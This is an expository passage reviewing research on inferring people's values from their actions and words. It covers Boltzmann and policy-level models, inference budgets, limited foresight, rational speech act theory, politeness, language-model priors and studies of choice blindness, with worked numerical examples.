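Prediction tests start from what people actually do. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan argue that the ordinary Boltzmann model fails such tests because it treats each error as a fresh accident. They apply the formula to whole policies instead:

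P(π | R) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the expected total reward from following it. Better policies are more likely, but a person with a slightly bad policy keeps following it.

Suppose a woman can walk to work by a short route or a long one, and the Boltzmann formula gives the short route a probability of 88%. She takes the long route four days in a row. An observer who knows her reward function and applies the formula to each day separately still predicts a 12% chance that she takes the long route on the fifth day.

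A simplified policy version assumes that she has a usual route, which she takes nine days in ten, and that there is initially an 88% chance it is the short one. After four days on the long route, the odds that the long route is her usual one are about 890 to 1, so the model predicts with 90% confidence that she will take it again.

A realistic game has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into complete policies. They rewarded it for policies that scored well and differed from one another. They also assumed that people tend to do the same thing whenever they are in the same situation. When they weakened this assumption, the predictions got worse.

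The tests used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. Each model predicted a player's next action from what the player had done so far. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's play in the same kitchen, although it had not been trained on recordings of people.

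A game session of about three minutes contains around 1,200 time steps, and in most of them the player does nothing. A model can therefore score well just by predicting that the player will stay put. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out these steps, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted better, so its failure looks less complete, though the policy model and the imitating network still predicted more accurately. Another model, which had no information about the aim of the game, had seemed to rival the policy model until they left those steps out.

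The comparison also used the same β for both models. Laidlaw and Dragan chose it because simulated players with any more noise scored almost nothing. A β fitted to the human players might have helped the ordinary model, but it probably would not have solved the problem, because each error in the model would still be independent of the last.

Better predictions also led to better teamwork. Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial players to cooperate with each model of a person, then paired them with a program that imitated human play. Players trained with the policy model did better than those trained with the ordinary one in all three kitchens. It made little difference whether the artificial player could remember what its partner had done earlier, so the advantage may have had little to do with adapting to a particular person's habits. However, they suggest that players with a memory may simply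 be harder to train.

They expect their model to infer rewards better too, but they left this for future work. In the walk to work example, suppose the observer doesn't know which route the woman prefers, and considers a preference for either one equally likely. Under the ordinary model, which treats each day as a separate choice, four days on the long route favour a preference for it by about 3,000 to 1. Under the habit model, the same four days favour it by only 7.4 to 1, the same as a single day under the ordinary model. This caution is sensible if she walks to work without thinking about it, but if she decides afresh each morning to take the long route because she would like to see the river, the observer will be far too slow to infer her preference.

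### Good options that are hard to find

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas, starts from a different weakness of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a player in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to reach. In another maze, the orange star is no further away, but the path to it is hard to find, and the player goes to the blue star. The formula gives the orange star the same probability in both mazes because the best path to it is equally good. An observer using the formula therefore can't conclude that the player still prefers orange but didn't find the path.

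*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* similarly points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

Jacob and colleagues assume instead that a person searches for a good action and stops after a limited number of steps, which they call an inference budget:

P(a | s, R) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

The sum runs over possible budgets b. P(b) is the probability that the person has that budget, and the last term is the probability of choosing action a after searching for b steps. The observer learns the budgets and the rewards together from the person's behaviour.

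Simulating a separate search for every budget would take a long time. The researchers avoid this with search methods that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A 20-step search passes through the results of every shorter search, so a single run covers all budgets up to 20 steps.

The first test used simulated players in mazes with five exits, with planning budgets that ranged from one step ahead to 20. The method predicted 44% of the players' moves, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. A large advantage was likely, because the players had been programmed to search exactly as the method assumes. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly, and the paper suggests that its remaining errors came entirely from the rewards it had inferred, which means it could model the players' limits correctly and still be wrong about what they wanted.

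With real people, the gains were much smaller. In 948 recorded games, one player described one of three colours so that another player could pick it out, and the models had to work out which colour the speaker meant. The speaker's budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would understand the words. When the researchers fitted budgets to groups of players with similar skill, the new method was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped the games by difficulty, the new method did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A model that took the words literally was right 83.3% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

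In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of people's moves. A model that fitted a separate search setting for each level of playing strength predicted 43.8%, and a network that imitated people without searching predicted 42.1%. Neither of the first two is a plain Boltzmann model, so comparing them doesn't show how much the method improves on one.

The inferred budgets were more informative than these percentages suggest. Stronger chess players had larger budgets, as did players with more time to think. In the colour game, speakers appeared to reason about their listeners only when the colours were hard to tell apart. An observer could use such estimates to decide whether someone who chose badly needed a hint. But everyone in these games wanted to win, so the researchers could not test whether the budgets help distinguish people with different aims.

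### Foresight that changes with the situation

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from simulator recordings of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a busy road and 47 people overtaking cars on a highway. They compared their method with the standard one, which assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future and then choose by the Boltzmann formula.

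Their own method learns one reward function and several planners, which add up that reward over different numbers of steps. The planners look 2 to 10 steps ahead at the crossing and 12 to 24 on the highway, and each uses a learned estimate of what comes after that. The method then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation, so a player can look less far ahead when a car is close. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's in episodes not used for training.

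| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner with a fixed limit | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several planners, weights fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The full method beat the standard one by about 10 percentage points at the crossing and 9 on the highway. At the crossing, most of the gain came from switching to a single planner with limited foresight. On the highway, most of it came from using several planners and letting their weights vary. The version with fixed weights had as many parameters as the full method, so the gain from letting the weights vary isn't just due to extra parameters.

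Imitation still predicted best in both games, without any account of what the players wanted, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect.

The new method predicted behaviour better, but the rewards it inferred were fairly similar to the standard method's. The average correlation between the two was about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of the new method correlated with one another only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Assuming unlimited foresight may have been harmless in these games, or both methods may share some other error, and we can't distinguish these possibilities from this comparison.

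Both methods separated what players wanted from what they most often did. Kim and colleagues divided the road crossing into ten kinds of situation, according to the player's position and the distance to the nearest car. In six, players waited more often than they stepped forward. The inferred rewards favoured stepping forward in all ten, which makes sense if players waited to get across safely.

The inferred foresight is less reliable as a description of a person. More anxious players tended to vary less in how far they looked ahead, but the correlation was only −0.30 and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for players' scores. On the highway, the estimated change in foresight near another car also varied considerably between training runs.

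### From games to values

Research on human planning independently supports models with limited search. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, explains that people cannot consider every possible sequence of choices, because even ten decisions with five options each allow nearly ten million. People instead look only a few steps ahead, drop unpromising lines early and break a problem into parts.

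Some of these shortcuts produce errors in a consistent direction. In one experiment, participants had to accept large losses to reach later gains, and they tended to stop considering a sequence of moves when it looked unpromising. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality could wrongly infer that they cared little about the later gains. In another experiment, people traced a path through a scrolling pattern of discs to collect as much reward as possible. Under pressure, they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, rather than calculating less precisely. This fits a limited search better than it fits random noise in the value of each action.

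But the richer models still include noise. In their review, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a successful model of how people play four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. The model searches ahead, adds random errors to its evaluation of each position, and randomly overlooks some features of the board. Expert players search deeper and overlook less. They also find that no theory yet describes human planning in chess step by step.

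Most studies of planning use simple tasks that participants learn quickly and have little reason to care about, as the review acknowledges. These tasks are very different from the decisions in which people's values matter most. An Overcooked player knows that the aim is to deliver soup, finds out within seconds whether a move has worked and can try again. Someone choosing between two careers has no score to aim for and may not know for ten years whether the choice was a good one. The models in this section describe how people fail to reach an aim, and none of the tests covers people who are unsure which aim is worth having or who would regret reaching theirs.

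The case for richer models is weaker for choices between goods, which are closer to personal taste. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compared several of these models with approximate rational choice, in which people maximise their own preferences with some errors. One of its two experimental datasets came from choices among four dresses. For all but a few participants, approximate rational choice gave more specific information about what would be good for the person than any of the richer models, even when those models fitted the choices perfectly. The paper offers little hope of a general answer to whether such people are noisy maximisers or are following some other rule exactly.

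## Adding speech to the observation model

An observer who sees only someone's actions has to guess the aims behind them. But a student who has put off a paper for a week can say that she still wants to finish it. To use this evidence, the observer has to extend the observation model from P(actions | R) to P(actions, words | R), the probability of what she does and says if her reward function is R.

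### The joint model

The rules of probability always allow the observer to split this model in two:

P(actions, words | R) = P(actions | R) × P(words | R, actions)

The last factor includes the actions because they can affect what people say. A man who has just walked past the bakery may remark that he'll get bread on the way home. Researchers often simplify by assuming that what people say depends only on R. The observer then multiplies the prior by the probabilities of the actions and the words given R.

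Jeon and colleagues build both factors from the Boltzmann formula. They treat every kind of evidence, including a demonstration, a push on a robot's arm and a sentence, as a noisy choice from a set of options. A sentence has no reward of its own, so they add a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. "Avoid the rug", for instance, becomes the set of all routes that stay off the rug, each equally likely. The probability of the sentence then depends on the average reward of those routes:

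P(utterance | R) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the behaviour it describes)

Each kind of evidence can have its own β and its own choice set, so the model allows for someone who walks carelessly but speaks carefully. Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the pieces are independent given R.

### How a speaker chooses words

Rational speech act theory is the standard account of such choices in cognitive science. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a woman who says she ate some of the cookies. Most listeners conclude that she didn't eat all of them, although her statement would still be true if she had.

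The theory explains this in three steps. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what words mean and rules out whatever would make the statement false. The speaker then chooses an utterance u to convey a fact w, with a probability that rises with how strongly the literal listener would come to believe w:

P(u | w) ∝ exp(β × ln P_literal(w | u))

Finally, the real listener applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker.

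Suppose the woman is equally likely to have eaten all the cookies or only part of them. Hearing "all" would make the literal listener certain that she ate them all, while hearing "some" would leave the probability at 50%. With β at 1, a woman who ate them all says "all" twice as often as "some", while a woman who ate only part of them has to say "some". A listener who hears "some" should therefore be 75% confident that she left a few. With β at 3, the figure is 90%, because a more careful speaker who ate them all would rarely say "some".

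Inferences from speech depend on what else the speaker could have said, just as inferences from actions depend on the choice set. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a robot not to go into the water. The robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put. They show that their treatment of language is equivalent to rational speech act theory.

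Versions of the theory can still differ in what the speaker is trying to achieve. A speaker who wants to inform will say what is true, but one who only wants the listener to act well might exaggerate, for example by calling a decent mushroom delicious to make sure the listener picks it.

### Words and the level at which people plan

Speech could help with the low-level failures described earlier, because people tend to name their goals at the level at which they plan. The man at the junction chose an errand rather than a series of footsteps, and "I'm off to buy bread" would describe that choice. Similarly, if someone says "I forgot that I changed my password", an observer can attribute ten apparent typing slips to that single mistake.

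This advantage disappears if the observer models speech as a series of separate noisy sounds or keystrokes. Suppose someone texts the student to ask whether she wants to finish the paper. She doesn't, but she replies "yes" to be polite. The earlier typing model treats each keystroke as a separate choice and gives any particular wrong key a probability of about 1 in 4,900. A student whose true answer was "no" would therefore have had to hit three wrong keys in a row: "y" for "n", "e" for "o", and "s" instead of the send key. The probability of that is about 1 in 118 billion, so the observer takes her polite reply as near-proof that she wants to finish, even though she made a single choice to be polite and then typed accurately.

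Language models avoid this error. They also calculate the probability of a text piece by piece, but each piece's probability depends on the pieces before it, so a single decision early in a sentence can account for everything that follows.

### A late paper and a statement

Suppose an observer initially considers it equally likely that the student does or doesn't want to finish the paper. Under its Boltzmann model of her actions, a week of delay is 20 times as probable if she doesn't want to finish. After she delays for a week, the odds are 20 to 1 against her wanting to finish, so the probability that she does is about 5%.

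She then says, "I want to finish it." If she would say this with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, the statement multiplies the odds in favour by 18 and raises the probability to 47%. If politeness would lead her to say it with probability 0.6 even when it is false, the statement multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 7%.

Another week of delay cancels the effect of even the honest statement. The odds fall by a factor of 20 again, and the probability drops to 4%. If the action model is right, the probability should drop, since a student who wanted to finish would probably have started by now. But if the model is wrong about how people treat unpleasant tasks, the same error is added every week, and one statement can't offset the total.

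Repeating the statement doesn't solve the problem. An observer that treated ten repetitions as independent would multiply the odds by 18 for each one, or about 3.6 trillion in total, even if she kept saying it for the same polite reason. The outcome would then depend on whether the observer had recorded more weeks or more statements.

Speech helps for longer when it supports a better explanation of the actions. Suppose a second observer assigns a prior probability of 50% to the student not wanting to finish, 45% to her wanting to finish and acting as the Boltzmann model predicts, and 5% to her wanting to finish but procrastinating. A procrastinator is as likely to delay as a student who doesn't want to finish. The table shows each observer's probability that she wants to finish.

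| What the observer has seen or heard | No allowance for procrastination, honest speaker | No allowance for procrastination, polite speaker | Allowance for procrastination, honest speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of delay | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| The statement | 47% | 7% | 72% |
| A second week of delay | 4% | 0.4% | 65% |
| A third week of delay | 0.2% | 0.02% | 64% |

Further delay hardly changes the second observer's estimate, because procrastination and indifference predict delay equally well. Her statement distinguishes the two, and without it this observer would have ended at 9%. An observer of the simulated student Alice also did better once it allowed for procrastination, but it had to wait until the deadline to find out that she would do the work.

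The second observer still depends on her honesty. If she is as polite as in the middle column, its probability settles at only 13%.

### Speakers who want to please

The politeness in this example can also come from a formula. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes a common way of extending rational speech act theory to speakers with two aims:

U(u) = γ × (how well u informs the listener) + (1 − γ) × (how much u pleases the listener)

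The speaker chooses an utterance by the Boltzmann formula, with this U as the value of each utterance. The speaker cares only about informing when γ is 1 and only about pleasing when γ is 0.

Suppose the student's supervisor asks whether she wants to finish. A "yes" would make a literal listener 95% sure that she does, and a "no" would make the listener 5% sure. The supervisor would be 3 units more pleased if certain that she wants to finish than if certain that she doesn't. With β and γ both at 1, a student who doesn't want to finish says "yes" 5% of the time. Lowering γ to 0.4 raises this to 61%. A student who does want to finish says "yes" about 95% of the time at either value of γ.

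Politeness therefore weakens the welcome answer as evidence much more than the unwelcome one. When γ is 0.4, a "yes" multiplies the odds that she wants to finish by 1.5, while a "no" divides them by nearly 7.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, developed a fuller model of this kind. Their speaker, Ann, has to tell Bob what she thinks of his poem, which deserves between zero and three hearts. She can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or put "not" in front of any of these. Bob, who knows that people can be kind as well as honest, has to infer both the quality of the poem and Ann's balance between the two aims:

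P(quality, balance | words) ∝ P(words | quality, balance) × P(quality) × P(balance)

If Ann says "terrible", the poem almost certainly is terrible, but if she says "amazing", it may be very good or she may just be trying to be nice. The model also gives Ann a third aim, to look both honest and kind, which makes her prefer less precise, indirect phrases such as "not bad".

The researchers then asked people to choose what a speaker would say when trying to be informative, kind or both. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that speakers trying to be both used more indirect language about poor work, for example calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The fitted model estimated the balance each group wanted to project, on a scale from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. It was 0.36 for people trying to be both, 0.37 for those trying to be kind and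 0.49 for those trying to be informative, which is still far from the purely informative speaker of the basic theory.

An observer therefore has to infer γ as well as R, and it can't tell from a single "yes" whether a student is keen or only polite. To tell the difference, it would need to hear the student speak when it already knew the truth, or when the student had no reason to please anyone. How honest people's statements are in practice is an empirical question.

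### Learning preferences from requests

The wording of a request can tell us more about a person's values than the requested action alone. Suppose a customer says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The choice alone might suggest a taste for expensive travel. But the customer could have said "the expensive flight" and instead named the airline, which suggests that the airline mattered more.

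Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, turned this idea into a speaker model with two parts:

P(u | R, options) = α × P_action(u | R, options) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | R)

The first part is the probability of the speaker saying u to get the best flight on offer, and the second is the probability of them saying u to describe their preferences in general. The weight α represents how much the speaker cares about the present booking compared with future ones.

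To test the model, the researchers paired online workers for a booking game. One player was a customer with randomly assigned preferences about eight features, such as airline and price. The other was an assistant, who had to learn these preferences over six rounds, each with a new set of three flights. The assistant scored points for booking the right flight, and more for doing so without asking for help. The players produced 2,568 messages over 813 games. Some messages described one flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), some described a general preference ("anything but american"), and many did a bit of both.

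The model with both parts was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of actions. But Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The advantage might be different with customers who explain themselves badly.

Sumers and colleagues studied how speakers choose between instructions and descriptions. They asked 99 people to act as guides for tourists who wanted to pick mushrooms. For each tourist, the guide could either name a mushroom to pick or give the value of one feature, such as spots. Some tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches.

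When the tourist had only one patch to visit, guides preferred instructions. Otherwise they preferred descriptions, which are more useful in places the guide hasn't seen. Almost all guides used both at some point. The researchers then gave the guides' 2,772 pieces of advice to simulated listeners and measured how well each listener would do in new patches. A listener that always chose the best mushroom would average 1.75.

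A listener that took the advice literally averaged 0.79. One that assumed every guide was thinking only of the present patch averaged 0.83, and one that assumed every guide was planning for four patches averaged 0.91. A listener that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking averaged 0.94, slightly better than the 0.93 averaged by a listener that knew how many patches the tourist would visit. The guides evidently didn't follow the theory exactly, so a listener that was less certain about them made better use of their advice.

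The guides also departed from the theory by often choosing the true description even when a false one would have earned the tourist more. The model predicted that they would exaggerate in such cases, because it assumed that speakers care only about how well the listener does. The guides' truthfulness is encouraging for an observer that relies on speech, although they had no reason to deceive anyone and no preferences of their own at stake.

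### Combining words with actions

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested a full joint model. They used a two-player version of the game with gems, keys and locked doors, in which a robot helps a person who wants one of four gems. At the start, the person may give the robot an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" In one example, the person can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door. The instruction therefore makes the two gems near the blue door more likely goals before anyone has moved.

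The observer uses the Boltzmann formula for the actions. For the words, it works out the best plan for each gem and picks out the steps the robot would have to perform. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely someone would be to express those steps in the words the person used. Silence is also evidence, because the observer assumes that a person who needs the robot's help will ask for it 95% of the time, and that one who doesn't will stay silent 95% of the time. Silence therefore favours goals that need no help by 19 to 1.

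The researchers showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The model's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.96 when both had the instructions and at 0.92 when neither did. The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true goal.

| | Before any action | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
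| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Speech let the model infer the goal sooner but hardly changed its final inference. The people in these scenes acted much as the Boltzmann model assumes, so their actions alone would eventually have revealed the goal. Ying and colleagues also report, from informal experience, that the model can make mistakes when the person stands idle for a few extra steps. This is a smaller version of the problem in the late-paper example, where the observer treats a delay as evidence about the goal.

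Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a more active part in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their system, CLIPS, infers the person's goal and then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost to the person. If someone asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem they probably want, CLIPS fetches both. CLIPS learns only from what the person does and says. If the robot hadn't moved yet and treated its own stillness as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person didn't need help.

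The researchers tested it on 30 problems with gems and 25 in a simulated household, where a person might put three plates on a table and ask for "the forks and knives". The results table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
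| Actions and words (human viewers) | 0.67 | not tested |
| Actions and words (GPT-4V) | 0.29 | not tested |

Using both kinds of evidence clearly worked better than using either alone. However, the researchers had designed many of the problems so that the words were ambiguous without the actions, which favours a method that combines them. The last row is out of date, since GPT-4V is several generations behind current models.

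These observers chose from short lists of goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) removed the list in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their system, BALI, helps a person cook without being given a list of possible dishes. The person states a preference, such as wanting a quick Italian dinner, and starts work. A language model proposes dishes that fit and scores how relevant each possible next step is to those dishes and to the stated preference. When BALI is uncertain enough to justify interrupting, it asks a question, such as whether the sauce should be red or white.

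The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes. The table compares versions that used the same small language model. A mistake is an unnecessary step by the robot.

| Evidence used | Mistakes per session | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 13.1 | 56.4% |
| Actions | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| Both | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| Both, plus answers to questions | 4.1 | 75.2% |

Combining words and actions greatly reduced mistakes but barely improved the best guess, perhaps because many early steps are useful for several dishes. Asking roughly two questions per session improved the guess more. With a bigger language model, the full system made 3.1 mistakes and guessed right 78.9% of the time. But the simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds, and the only real cooks were three members of the research group, who each tried the system once.

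In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to work out the characters' options, and gave no weight to what the characters said. Across six experiments, 1,554 people read short stories, such as one in which two people eat from the same burrito. They then judged how much the pair wanted the food, how hard it would have been to get a knife, or how close the two were. The language model read each story, listed other things the pair could have done, and rated every option for effort and for the personal exposure it involved.

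An inverse-planning model then combined these ratings. In the model, exposure causes discomfort and closeness reduces that discomfort. Sharing a burrito is therefore evidence of a close relationship, but weaker evidence if the pair were starving or there was no knife nearby. The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at about 0.99. A version without relationships could not explain how relationships affected those judgements. These tests compare the model with people's attributions, so it may reproduce their mistakes about what such behaviour means. The model's main advance is that nobody had to write the choice set by hand.

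In the experiments with speakers, the speaker wanted the listener to understand, the task was small, and the researchers had usually assigned the goal or drawn it from a short list. None of these experiments tested someone like the student, whose words and actions conflict. They provide good evidence that speech adds information when the model of action is roughly right, but very little evidence about whether speech can correct a wrong model.

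### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models might supply the assumptions about people's mistakes that behaviour can't, because people write so much about why they and others act as they do. For example, a chess champion who gives away a queen in a title match has blundered, but a father who does so against his six-year-old may be trying to lose. A language model can tell these cases apart, as can anyone who has read enough stories and sports reports.

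An observer could ask a language model directly what a person wants, or ask how likely the person's behaviour would be under each possible goal and then apply Bayes' rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) takes the second approach for a robot that is building something with a person whose target it can't see. For each possible target, a language model generates plausible human actions, and the robot compares these with what the person has done. Similar methods can supply the probability of an utterance, as in CLIPS, or the choice set, as in the work on relationships. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used a language model for the simpler job of turning descriptions from the flight-booking game into lists of relevant features.

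The approach could correct the action model in the example of the late paper. A language model's training data includes many accounts of students who put off work they cared about. Suppose the model estimates that a week of delay is only twice as likely if the student doesn't want to finish as if she does, rather than 20 times as likely. After the delay and an honest statement, the odds that she wants to finish would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A second week of delay would lower the probability only to 82%.

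This doesn't refute the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal values. The extra assumptions come from the people who wrote the text, and are only as good as their judgement. Their judgement is good enough for the blundering champion, but it helps less with the man who says he wants to save for retirement but spends his whole salary, because writers disagree about such people too. A language model may return the most common opinion, or the one its developers trained it to prefer, and either could be wrong about him.

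Using one language model for both actions and words also risks related errors in how it interprets them. People tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, and the model has learned from those descriptions. If it overestimates how often people who miss deadlines care about their work, it may also overestimate how sincere they are when they say they care. The two errors would then reinforce each other, and the agreement between words and actions would look like confirmation.

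The goals in these methods are also usually short descriptions, such as "she wants to finish the paper". A reward function would have to specify how much sleep she would give up to finish it and whether she would accept a worse paper to finish on time. A language model can also estimate these trade-offs, but its estimates would be guesses about an average student unless the observer had evidence about this one.

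### Inferring values from other values

Most things people care about never come up in their behaviour or conversation. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Few people have had the chance to demonstrate this preference, but we can confidently attribute it to a stranger because we assume the stranger values their health and believes scorpions are dangerous.

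De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI could do the same, since people value many things only as a means to others. The value of an outcome o is then the value it has in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The sum is over the outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value with regard to x if o happens minus that expected value if o doesn't happen, both calculated from the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

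Suppose a woman regards having the flu as 100 units worse than not having it. She believes a vaccination would lower her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%, and she dislikes the injection by 1 unit. The lower risk is worth 6 units to her, so being vaccinated is worth 5 units overall. An observer that knows how she feels about the flu can predict that she will want the vaccine, even if it has never seen her visit a clinic. It can also infer her dislike of the flu from her appointment at the clinic.

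De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this structure, because an observer might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. The criticism fits models that attach rewards directly to whatever people choose. It applies less to models that include consequences, like the junction model, in which walking left is valuable only because it leads to the bakery. But such models contain only the few consequences a researcher has written into them, and people's reasons extend much further.

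Speech is especially useful here because people often give reasons. If the student says that she needs the paper to graduate, and the observer already knows that she wants to graduate, it has grounds to think she wants to finish the paper even before it looks at her behaviour. Suppose this raises the prior from 50% to 90%. After a week of delay and the honest statement, the probability would be 89% instead of 47%. After a second week it would still fall to 29%, because a better prior doesn't correct the Boltzmann model's error about delay.

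The proposal also has the ambiguity that affects inferences from behaviour. If the observer knows only that vaccination is worth 5 units to the woman, it can't tell whether she fears the flu or enjoys visits to the clinic. It needs to know some of her basic values and beliefs first, and any error in those will affect everything it derives from them. People are also less consistent than the formula implies. Someone may value health, believe that exercise improves it, and still not want to exercise.

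De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, and leaves open which value an AI should act on when a person's desire depends on a false belief. Suppose a man wants to smoke only because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health. The formula gives smoking a positive value under his beliefs and a negative one under accurate beliefs. An AI that inferred everything about him correctly would still have to choose between the two.

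## How well statements report what people want

In the late-paper example, the weight of the student's statement depended on how often she would say it when it was false. An observer that listens to real people needs an estimate of how often they do this, and also a view of what would make such a statement false. Jessica Taylor and two critics disagreed about the second point in the comments on Taylor's essay arguing that aligning AI with human values is difficult.

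### A dispute about where values are

Taylor assumes that the human brain contains one or more systems that approximately maximise something, and defines a person's values as what those systems maximise. Statements are then only indirect evidence of a person's values, and Taylor considers them unreliable because of preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want, usually under social pressure. Upbringing may also affect people's motives, but Taylor expects it to affect their statements more, since statements are easier to fake. An observer would therefore need something like inverse planning to find out what people want.

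Beren Millidge replied that language models already understand human values very well as people express them in words. Millidge doubts that anyone could write these values down as a mathematical function, because they are "mostly linguistic constructs". *Computational anatomy of human values* (Millidge, 2023) holds that these values still guide what people do.

The other critic, who writes as gallabytes, pointed out that children work out what people value. gallabytes also argued that values can't be very deeply built into the brain, because human cultures have produced both the Jains, who avoid harming even insects, and the Mongols under Genghis Khan. gallabytes suggested collecting a large dataset of people's preferences and training a model to predict their judgements.

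Taylor accepted that this would teach a model what people would say about their values, but not what they want. People would also have reasons not to let an AI that optimises for their approval control the future. It is also hard to see how anyone could reward a system for an honest estimate of someone's values. We can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but values are states of mind, so nobody has the right answers to check the estimate against.

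That last objection also applies to inverse planning, because nobody can check a reward function inferred from actions either. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the same actions fit many different reward functions. Distrusting what people say therefore doesn't by itself justify trusting an interpretation of their actions. gallabytes's proposal has a similar weakness, because a model could correctly predict all of people's judgements, including those they make out of politeness or shame.

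Part of the dispute is over the word "values". Taylor thinks that writers have used it both for inborn motives and for what people learn to endorse, and that "preferences" would have been clearer. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires communication in language. This could be true even if many statements about what people want were false, so it doesn't settle how much weight to give a statement. The weight depends partly on whether people know what they want and partly on whether they say it.

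### Knowing what one wants and knowing why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

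In another of their experiments, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. The students said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as a stranger would, from general beliefs about why people do things.

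This is evidence that people's accounts of their reasons are unreliable. It is weaker evidence against their accounts of what they want, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. The stockings were also identical, so the shoppers had no real preference to report.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people recognise their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at once, and no more than 26% even including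 people who later said they had suspected something. When participants missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

People can also fail to notice when their stated opinions are reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked.

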